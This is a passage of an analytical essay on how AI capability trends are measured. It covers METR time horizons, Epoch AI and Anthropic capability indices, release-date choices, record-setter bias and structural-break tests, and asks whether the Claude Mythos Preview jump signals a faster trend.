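Depending on the row of the table, Mythos Preview is evidence of a decline, a slight slowdown, or growth six times as fast as METR's trend since 2023, which doubles every 129 days. The table also treats the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 as exact. If the two models' errors are independent, including both lowers the shortest plausible doubling time from 28 days to 23, and a decline remains possible.

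METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours is a minimum, so 147 days is the longest doubling time consistent with a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, not a best guess. For the same reason, METR's result only weakly supports Donahue's prediction. The two figures match, but METR stops trusting its own measurements at 16 hours.

The 40-hour prediction is inside METR's interval, while the 68-hour and 87-hour predictions are outside it. However, the evidence for 40 hours is thin. With a β of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 29% of 40-hour tasks, so it would complete at least two out of three about one time in five. Anthropic's research tasks may also suit the model better or worse than METR's do.

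Another forum estimate used an assumed 80% horizon and gave a doubling time of 34 to 40 days, or a 2.9- to 3.5-fold rise in 61 days. Switching to the 80% horizon doesn't avoid the problem, because METR calculates it from the same fitted curve, by dividing the 50% horizon by 4^(1/β). Any error in the slope, β, therefore affects the 80% horizon too.

Researchers also disagree about how long 80% horizons are. METR's alternative curves raised them by up to 100% for recent models, while Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded that the published ones are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss treats this as a shift of similar size for every model and found that it moves forecasts by no more than about a year. That finding applies only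 when all the horizons come from the same method. An assumed 80% horizon for one model and a measured one for another could differ severalfold for reasons unrelated to progress.

METR's measurement couldn't have shown whether growth had sped up. At a doubling time of 129 days, a model released 61 days after Opus 4.6 should have a horizon of about 17 hours. If growth were three times as fast, the horizon should be about 32 hours. Both are well inside the measurement's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

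METR's scores for unchanged models have also shifted by about as much as the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which was from 12 to 16 hours. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it reran some models on the original tasks. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes, a difference well within its error bars. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes.

### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

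Saturation worsened with the next model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 generally outperformed the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR judged it "roughly on-trend", based partly on additional information from Anthropic. That judgment may well be right, but the task results alone could not have ruled out a much larger advance.

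A METR employee had expected this problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published before METR tested Mythos Preview, predicted that METR might struggle through the end of 2026 to create similar software tasks that were hard enough. The post also notes that AI agents had already written, imperfectly, a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. These projects had very precise specifications, which makes them easier for AI than their length suggests, but they still indicate that a measured horizon of several hours can understate what a model can do on some kinds of work.

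METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update and warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The additions include more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

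Such tasks raise the limit of what METR can measure, but they introduce other errors. Human judges are less consistent than an automatic grader. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task is also expensive, so estimated lengths will probably remain common among the longest tasks, where they most affect results for the newest models.

### How the scale itself can produce a jump

Even a perfectly measured horizon can jump without an unusual advance in capability, because some doublings are easier than others. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to the results of 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

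In an invented example, difficulty normally rises by one unit whenever the time a human needs doubles, but by only a quarter of a unit per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. A one-unit improvement then raises a model's horizon from one hour to two hours, or from two minutes to about 30 minutes. If each improvement took two months, the implied doubling times would be two months and about two weeks, although capability grew at the same speed in both cases.

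METR's published chart largely hides this jump. Its method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and it uses a model's results on tasks of every length. As a result, the published horizons closely track Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability (R² = 0.996 after rescaling, where 1 is a perfect match). But for models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, the published figure can be a poor estimate of the task length at which they succeed half the time. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they used, mostly because it fit these same models better.

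For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curves. The flat stretch therefore can't explain the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, since both models are far above it. But nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours. If there is, a modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from two days to two weeks. An unusually steep stretch would make fast progress look slow.

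These findings are compatible with ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, in which doubling times changed by less than 10% while individual horizons changed by far more. METR's trend since 2019 covers more than 14 doublings, from two seconds to 12 hours, and only about four of them lie in the flat stretch, so an uneven scale has a limited effect on the average growth rate. But two consecutive releases can both lie in an unusually flat or steep part of the scale, which would distort the entire measured gain between them.

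The long-run trend is less robust to changes in the tasks. METR's January update, which used new tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The long-run estimates changed by about a fifth, so they are still far more stable than the doubling time for a single pair of models, which ranges from 21 to 147 days.

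ErnestScribbler also describes a bias that could change the estimated growth rate but can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the error grows with difficulty. Unlike an error that multiplies all the recorded times by the same factor, this would change the slope of the trend line. For example, if tasks that are really ten times as long appeared to be only eight times as long, the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

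## Which date a model gets and which models are counted

A growth rate is a gain divided by a length of time, so it depends on which date each model is given. At least six dates could mark a new AI model's arrival: when its developer finishes training it, lets staff use it, gives it to outside evaluators, announces it, opens it to selected customers, and releases it to everyone. Some models go through these steps within weeks, others take many months, and a few are never released to everyone.

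### One model, several dates

The date assigned to OpenAI's o3 can vary by about five months, depending on which event is used. Thompson (2024) estimates that its training ended in November 2024. OpenAI announced it on December 20 and released it on April 16, 2025, 117 days later. Twelve days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of a "change of plans" and said the company would release o3 "after all" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A different business decision could have moved the release by months without making the model any better or worse.

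Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day its developer "first publicly announced" it. Taken literally, that definition puts o3 in December 2024, but METR plots it in April 2025, when OpenAI released it. April is easier to defend because METR tested the released version, which may have differed from the one OpenAI showed in December.

Sometimes the score and the date belong to different models. Kwa and colleagues could not test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offered them. They tested the closest available substitutes, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and gave them the originals' release dates. That is reasonable if the substitutes are equivalent, since the chart is meant to show when a level of capability first appeared.

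METR's publication dates can be spaced differently from the models' announcement dates. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 77 days later, although Anthropic had announced the two models 61 days apart. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and skips some models. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. Evaluators can also start before a model's release. METR received a preliminary version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model.

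Epoch AI mostly uses release dates, and it also dates o3 to April 16. But it includes some models that their developers never released, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla (March 29, 2022) and Google's PaLM (April 4, 2022). Their dates must be those of an announcement or a paper.

Anthropic tests whether its AECI trend changed when particular models were released. Mythos Preview had no general release, so the nearest equivalent is April 7, when Anthropic announced it and gave access to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations. A chart of programmers' output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks both the date staff received access to the model and the date the company released it.

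The best date depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The general release date is right for predicting what the public will be able to use. Someone studying whether AI speeds up research inside a company would want the date of first internal use, because that is when the model could start to help. Outsiders rarely know that date or when training ended.

### What a wrong date does to a rate

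If the true interval between two models is D and their recorded dates give D + e, the calculated rate is D/(D + e) times the correct one. When the true interval is two months, dating the newer model a month too early gives an interval of one month and doubles the rate. Dating it a month too late gives three months and reduces the rate by a third. If the newer model is dated a month too late and the older one a month too early, the interval becomes four months and the rate halves.

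Over 24 months, a one-month error in the last date changes a growth rate calculated from the two endpoints by only about 4%. It changes the slope of a line fitted through nine evenly spaced releases by about 2%, because the other eight dates are still correct. Over the more than six years from GPT-2 to o3, even moving o3's date back by 117 days would change the average growth rate by about 5%.

An error in a model's date acts like an error in its score. If horizons double every four months, dating a model one month too late puts it 0.25 doublings below the trend line. That is half the typical measurement error of 0.5 doublings used in the earlier example, so score errors are usually the bigger problem on METR's chart.

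A delay between training and release doesn't affect the estimated rate of progress if it is the same for every model. If every developer released its models three months after training them, a chart of release dates would have the same slope as a chart of training dates, shifted three months to the right. The estimate is distorted when the delay varies between models, or when the forecaster uses an internal date for one model and a public date for another.

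One Epoch AI table dates the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to April 9, a week before o3, and another dates it to March 31. The gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 is 2.7 ECI points in 7 days (142 points a year) in the first table and 2.4 points in 16 days (55 points a year) in the second. The nine-day difference would not be noticeable in a trend over several years.

The date assigned to a model can also determine which models count as frontier models. On METR's enlarged task set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. If o3 is dated by its April release, the horizon doubled in 51 days. But o3 was announced in December, 66 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. Under that date, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set no record and drops out of the trend.

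### Re-dating the April 2026 jump

The gain of about 8 AECI points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is an analyst's reading of Anthropic's chart. The table keeps that gain fixed and changes only the newer model's date. The last column compares each result with the earlier pace, which Anthropic put at 15.7 points a year for models up to Opus 4.6.

| Date used for the newer model | Days after Opus 4.6 | Points a year | Multiple of the earlier pace |
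|---|---|---|---|
| March 8: a month before the announcement (hypothetical) | 31 | 94 | 6.0 |
| April 7: announcement and restricted access | 61 | 48 | 3.1 |
| May 8: METR publishes its measurement | 92 | 32 | 2.0 |
| June 9: general release of Claude Fable 5 | 124 | 24 | 1.5 |

The June date belongs to a later model, Claude Fable 5, so that row shows only how sensitive the calculation is to the date. Fable 5 was the first model in Mythos Preview's class that Anthropic made generally available. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic expected users to find comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.6 may not be 8 points. Fable 5 also wasn't continuously available after its general release, since Anthropic later suspended access and then restored it.

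The March row is probably too high for a different reason. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the public heard of it, but they presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too. If they had both models for equally long before those dates, the interval between the two internal dates is still 61 days.

Moving the date from April to June changes the April figure by 24 points a year, while misreading the gain by one point would change it by 6.

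The jump is above the old trend on any plausible date. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes 186 days and would have arrived on August 10, two months after Fable 5. But the date does affect how surprising the jump looks. The old pace predicts a gain of 2.6 points by April 7 and 5.3 by June 9, leaving 5.4 and 2.7 points unexplained. If each score has a typical error of one point, the April excess is 3.8 standard errors and the June excess is 1.9, which is borderline even before allowing for ordinary scatter between models.

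### Record-setters and lucky measurements

Fitting a trend line only to frontier models favors models whose measured scores were too high by chance, because those scores are more likely to set records.

Suppose three companies release equally capable models, and each measured horizon has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The highest of three draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring model's horizon is therefore overestimated by about 0.42 doublings on average, which makes it look about a third longer than it is. With ten such models, the average overestimate is 0.77 doublings. Errors shared by all the models don't affect which one scores highest, so if the correlation between errors is 0.5, the average overestimate for three models falls to 0.30 doublings.

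Exaggerated records mostly don't matter in a long trend, because exaggerating every record equally leaves the slope unchanged. Even if the number of contenders for each record grows from two to ten over three years, the exaggeration rises by about 0.5 doublings. If horizons double every four months, real growth over those three years is nine doublings, so the estimated rate is only about 5% too high.

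Luck distorts the doubling time more when two records come in quick succession. In the earlier example of releases two months apart, if luck adds 0.42 doublings to the newer model's result and none to the older one's, the apparent doubling time falls from four months to 2.2. The older record-setter was usually lucky too, which cancels some of the exaggeration. But people pay most attention to the pairs with the largest gains, and in those the newer model was probably the luckier one.

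A lucky record also affects which models count afterward. The next model has to beat the exaggerated score, so a model slightly better than the record-holder may be left out. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 in November 2025, just below the 150.33 that GPT-5 Pro had scored five weeks earlier. The rule therefore excludes GPT-5.1, although the credible interval for each score is more than three points wide. These chance effects average out with enough models, but few models set records. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in the trend for those years alone.

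### How frequent releases can look like faster progress

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point every month. The company releases a model every six months in the first year and every two months in the second. Between releases, the best public model stays the same while the internal one keeps improving.

The public score starts at 0 and rises to 6 after six months, so it averages 3 in the first year. In the second year, the company releases models scoring 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22, for an average of 17. The yearly average rises by 14 points, although the underlying capability rises by 12. The extra two points are a one-time gain from the shorter wait between a model's improvement and its release, so a line fitted across the schedule change overstates the rate of progress.

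A line fitted to individual releases gives each release equal weight, so six models from one busy year influence the line more than two from the year before. If progress was fast in the busy year, the line will exaggerate the average rate over the two years.

Frequent releases also create more short intervals, over which calculated rates can be misleading. Epoch AI lists three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between April 9 and June 17, 2025, with scores of 144.0, 142.5 and 146.2. The score fell at a rate of 20 points a year from the first version to the second, then rose at 32 points a year from the second to the third. Over the whole ten weeks, it rose at 11 points a year. The credible intervals of all three versions overlap, so the apparent decline and recovery may be noise.

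### When one company catches up

A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field by adopting methods others have already developed. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, while a rival 10 points behind gains 30. The rival catches up after eight months. Its own chart shows a gain of 20 points in that time, but the best score in the field has risen by only 10. After catching up, the rival has fewer methods left to copy, and its progress may slow.

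The April 2026 calculation compares two Anthropic models, so it can't show whether Anthropic was catching up with other companies or the whole field was accelerating. If another company's model was already ahead of Opus 4.6 on the same scale, Mythos Preview raised the field's best score by less than 8 points.

A later analysis shows how much the choice of companies can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The ratio was 1.4 when METR included all developers, and other choices in the analysis produced ratios from 1.1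 to 2.9.

Catching up would produce a gap like the one between 1.9 and 1.4, but METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its acceleration never happened. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and Anthropic's higher ratio may be more accurate.

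### Models that companies hold back

Withholding a model hides progress at first and can later make it appear all at once. Suppose a company releases model A in January and soon builds a stronger model, C, but withholds it. In June it releases B, which is one point better than A, and in July it releases C, which is eight points better than A. Progress from A to C was eight points in six months, or 16 points a year, but progress from B to C was seven points in one month, or 84 points a year, even though the company had built C long before July.

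In April 2026, Anthropic announced the stronger of two models first. It announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released the weaker Opus 4.7 to the public on April 16. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reports that Anthropic's own comparison showed the new public model behind the restricted one. A chart of record-setting models that considers every announced model leaves out Opus 4.7, because it set no record. A chart of Anthropic's generally available models includes Opus 4.7 but not Mythos Preview, so it misses the April jump and first shows progress at the top in June, with Fable 5.

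Some models don't appear on either kind of chart. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses a "Model 2" that Anthropic had not released by its August 2026 report. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep it internal, for example if it was specialized for the company's own work. Still, if Anthropic releases a successor, its gain over the last public model will include progress the company had already made with Model 2, which will make recent progress look faster than it was.

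### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

Every rule for choosing models has weaknesses, so a forecaster can try several and see whether the answer changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 16, 2026) prepared each of its datasets in four ways.

| Version | What it contains | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Weak, cheap and late models drag down the trend | Favors lucky scores; busy periods count more |
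| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | A model's score decides whether it counts | Leaves out other companies; includes models behind the leader |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Busy periods count more than quiet ones | More frequent releases can look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next, with a value for every day | More frequent releases look like faster progress | Assumes steady improvement between records |

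The table's last two columns are partly interpretation. Epoch AI states the purpose of interpolation, but the other purposes are inferred from how it built the datasets. For example, choosing models by name doesn't remove measurement error, but it prevents a model from being included because of a lucky score.

Two of Epoch AI's scores show how the daily versions differ. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.33 on October 7, 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro beat it with 153.99 on November 18. In the daily maximum, the score stays at 150.33 for six weeks and then rises 3.7 points in a day. In the interpolated version, it rises by about 0.09 points a day and reaches 152.16 on October 28, although no public model in the table had scored that high by then.

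Interpolation also uses information that nobody had at the time, because the line depends on the next record. That is acceptable for describing the past, but a forecaster in late October could not have drawn the line. In the invented example with the changing release schedule, interpolation recovers the true gain of 12 points a year because the company's progress was steady. After a sudden breakthrough, interpolation would spread the jump over the weeks before it happened.

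A year of daily data has 365 values, but if only six models set records that year, almost all of those values repeat the same six measurements or are interpolated between them. Treating the values as independent would make error bars far too narrow. Epoch AI accounted for this when it checked whether a few observations had determined which growth curve fitted best. It left out one model at a time from the data by release, but left out a continuous block covering a tenth of the points from the daily data.

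Epoch AI also varied how it scored the curves' predictions. For the two versions with one point per model, it averaged the prediction errors once over releases and once over interpolated days, so that a cluster of new models could not dominate the result. Its broad conclusions, including an acceleration on three of four measures, held in all four versions, so they probably did not result from release frequency or the record-setter rule alone.

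All four versions use the dates already attached to the models, and none can include a model that a company never disclosed. So trying different versions wouldn't reveal that a release date was late or that a company had held back its best model. To check for that, a forecaster has to recalculate the trend with alternative dates, as in the table for April 2026, and use the same kind of date for the older models.

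## Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend

A later fit by Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 index points above the line through the company's earlier models. People who accept that figure, the release date and the choice of models can still disagree about whether progress has sped up. A single point above the line could have several explanations, including a one-off jump and a faster trend, and each leads to a different forecast.

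### Four explanations for a high score

The simplest explanation is measurement error. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's error bars as "quite large". Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the score. If the excess is mostly error, it should shrink once the model is tested on harder benchmarks.

A level shift is a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old rate. A single discovery that improves every later model would cause one. Anthropic traced the gain to specific advances by its human researchers and kept those advances secret. That fits a level shift, unless such advances now come more often.

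A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes two ways it could happen. Models may be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over to much longer tasks. Or AI may be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they improve models faster. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI, but the company estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power. The researchers also had only earlier, weaker models to help them build Mythos Preview.

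The last explanation is that an unusually large training run brought progress forward. A company that scales up sharply gets next year's gains now, but it can't keep scaling at that rate, so later models improve more slowly until the old trend catches up. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor and infers that it is about five times as large. Price is weak evidence of size, since it also depends on demand and on how much profit a company wants. Todd considers a large training run one of the two most plausible explanations, along with a fluke, possibly combined with Anthropic catching up after lagging behind. Forecasting AI Futures also describes the jump as probably an outlier.

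### Why one new model cannot separate them

Let τ be the time in years since the trend may have changed, and let e be a model's excess, meaning its score minus the score that the old line predicts for its date. Then

e = L + cτ + measurement error

where L is the size of the level shift and c is the change in slope. If the change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview followed 61 days later, so τ is 61/365, or 0.167. Leaving out measurement error gives

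5.8 = L + 0.167c

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of L and c solve it. A pure level shift (L = 5.8, c = 0) does, and so does a pure slope change (L = 0, c = 34.7), which means growth about 35 points a year faster than before. An even mixture of the two also solves it, as does a jump of 8 points followed by growth 13 points a year slower than before. A more precise score wouldn't distinguish between these cases, because it would still give only one equation.

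The explanations differ in what they predict for later models.

| Explanation | Excess after 61 days | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 5.8 measured, 0 real | 0 | 0 |
| Progress brought forward | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Slope change | 5.8 | 17 | 35 |

The row for progress brought forward shows an extreme case, in which the best score doesn't improve until the old trend catches up. The old pace in Anthropic's later fit was 13.6 points a year, so catching up would take about five months from the release of Mythos Preview.

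The date of the change is also an assumption. If growth sped up when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, 134 days before Mythos Preview, a slope only 16 points a year steeper would explain the whole excess. But Opus 4.6 should then have scored about 3 points above the old line, and Forecasting AI Futures describes Anthropic's scores as following a straight line until Mythos Preview.

### What later releases would show

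A second model after the change provides the missing equation. If the two models have excesses e₁ and e₂ at times τ₁ and τ₂, the change in slope is

c = (e₂ − e₁) / (τ₂ − τ₁)

Recent scores on Epoch AI's public index have standard errors of nearly 2 points. By the same formula for the error of a slope, with an error of 2 points in each excess, a release two months after Mythos Preview would let us estimate c with a standard error of about 17 points a year. That gives an even chance of detecting a slope change of 35 points a year. An even chance of detecting an increase of 7 points a year, about half the old pace, would take two releases about ten months apart. A moderate acceleration could therefore go unnoticed for most of a year, though a very large one should be detectable within months.

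The later models must also be comparable. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi points out that the next Claude model was almost exactly on the old trend line, and takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its extra size. This is reasonable evidence about the effect of size, but weaker evidence about the slope at the frontier, because the newer model was not meant to beat Mythos Preview. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases from any company were also above trend.

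Epoch AI publishes a range that makes this check easier. For a record-setting model released on December 3, 2026, its trend predicts a score of 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. If points on Anthropic's scale were the same size as Epoch AI's, and the whole field had shared the change, a level shift of 5.8 points would put that model at 174.6, still inside the interval, while a slope steeper by 35 points a year since February would put it at about 197. A single later release could easily rule out the extreme slope change, but it would be hard to tell a level shift from ordinary scatter with only that release.

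### Why a breakpoint chosen afterward looks significant

Economists have long had to decide whether a trend in productivity or output has changed. The classic method, the Chow test, needs a breakpoint that the analyst chose without looking at the results, such as the date of a new law. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the breakpoint, and compares the squared errors:

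F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − m)]

Here S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines. The number of quantities allowed to change is k, which is 2 when both the level and the slope can change. There are n data points, and the two lines have m = 4 parameters in total. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

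That reasoning fails if the analyst first looks for the place where the data seem to bend. Even when the underlying trend is straight, random scatter means that two lines will fit best at some date. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighboring breakpoints share most of their data, so they are not independent, but searching a long series still produces a false alarm roughly a third of the time.

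The economist Richard Quandt's 1960 remedy was to calculate the statistic at every candidate date and judge the largest one. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, the analyst compares this maximum with the one expected if there were no break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large that expected maximum is for a wide class of models. The standard table is in a later correction, Andrews (2003). The thresholds below are for a 5% false-alarm rate and a statistic roughly equal to k times F, with no breakpoints allowed in the first or last 15% of the data.

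| What may change | Threshold for a date fixed in advance | Threshold after searching for the date |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| Two quantities, such as level and slope | 5.99 | 11.72 |

Even these thresholds can be too lenient. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. In an example with about 50 years of quarterly data on US economic output, the standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that chance would produce a statistic that large less than 1% of the time. Hansen then simulated data with no break, ran the same search on each simulated series and got a p-value of 0.106, which is not significant. Anthropic's trend has only nine frontier models, compared with about 200 quarters in Hansen's example. The theory behind the table also assumes that the explanatory variable doesn't drift over time, but here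 that variable is the release date, which always increases.

Simulation is a better approach for AI trends. A forecaster can keep the real release dates, generate thousands of sets of scores from a straight line plus realistic noise, and search each set for its best breakpoint. The share of sets with a bend at least as large as the observed one estimates how often noise alone would produce such a bend. Anthropic did a related check, refitting its index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out.

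Searching for a break has the opposite weakness at the end of a series, where Hansen notes that the usual tests have little power to detect one, although recent breaks matter most to forecasters. Another test by Andrews compares the latest run of deviations from the trend with earlier runs of the same length. With one new model and eight older ones, even the largest deviation is weak evidence of a break, because the newest model has a one-in-nine chance of having it by luck. Stronger conclusions require assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

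Conclusions about recent breaks also tend to change. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* describes mixed evidence of a slowdown after 1990, and conclusions varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones. Even when a break is real, Boot and Pick (2017) show in *A near optimal test for structural breaks* that forecasters do better to ignore it if it is small, because estimating the new trend from little data adds more error than keeping the slightly outdated one.

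### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic tested for acceleration by dividing the slope after a breakpoint by the slope before it. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures gives the slopes used to calculate two of these ratios.

| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Slope ratio |
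|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

When the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, the last segment contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it is a line through two points. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore the usual two-release calculation divided by the old pace. If the fitting procedure forces the two lines to meet at the breakpoint, the only new information behind the new slope is Mythos Preview's score.

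A slope of 67.4 points a year would mean a gain of about 11 points in 61 days, but the chart appears to show about 8. Forecasting AI Futures notes the mismatch and suggests that its reading of the chart may be off. A different date for Mythos Preview or the way the two lines join could also explain it.

Moving the breakpoint back to Opus 4.5 adds a third model but little information about the slope, because Opus 4.6 came out almost midway between the other two. Every version of the test also depends on the same final score, Mythos Preview's. If that score were 3 points too high and the segments were fitted separately, correcting it would reduce the ratios of 4.28 and 1.86 to about 3.1 and 1.3. The three breakpoints show how sensitive the result is, but they are not independent signs of acceleration. Anthropic reported that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data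 and the method.

### Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves

With more data, forecasters can tell a jump from a faster trend. Epoch AI tried this in its April 2026 report, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared each dataset in the four ways already described.

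Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each dataset. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five got steeper over time, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

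A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far later scores were from the predictions. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until the data ran out. This method, called expanding-window validation, is similar to how a forecaster would update after each release. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

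The two separate lines performed best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast as other models' trend. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have recently trained their models on. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works well. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are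 harder to grade.

By sorting models by type, Epoch AI avoided the worst problem with searching for a breakpoint, which is choosing the date that gives the largest bend in the trend. But it chose this split when the arrival of reasoning models was already a popular explanation for faster progress, so the test was not blind. Developers also began using more computing power per answer and more trial-and-error training at around the same time, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered.

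In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and other models by 6. Its two trend lines were 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. That gap is the level shift, and the difference of about 8 points a year is the slope change.

It took a long time for a one-off jump to become distinguishable from a faster trend. The table shows how far some record-setting reasoning models were above Epoch AI's line for other models, extended past its end in February 2025.

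| Model | Release | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 8.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 18.8 |

Someone comparing the first two rows in December 2024 would have seen growth 17 points a year faster than the old trend, about twice the increase Epoch AI eventually found. In October 2025, a forecaster comparing o3 with GPT-5 Pro would have seen the excess over the old trend stay almost the same for six months, and might have concluded that reasoning models had brought a one-off jump. The faster trend became clear only over the next six months.

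Epoch AI's April report came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and weeks before METR published a horizon for that model. The report's result therefore concerns the change in 2024 and does not address whether a further acceleration began in 2026.

### Four curves that fit METR's data

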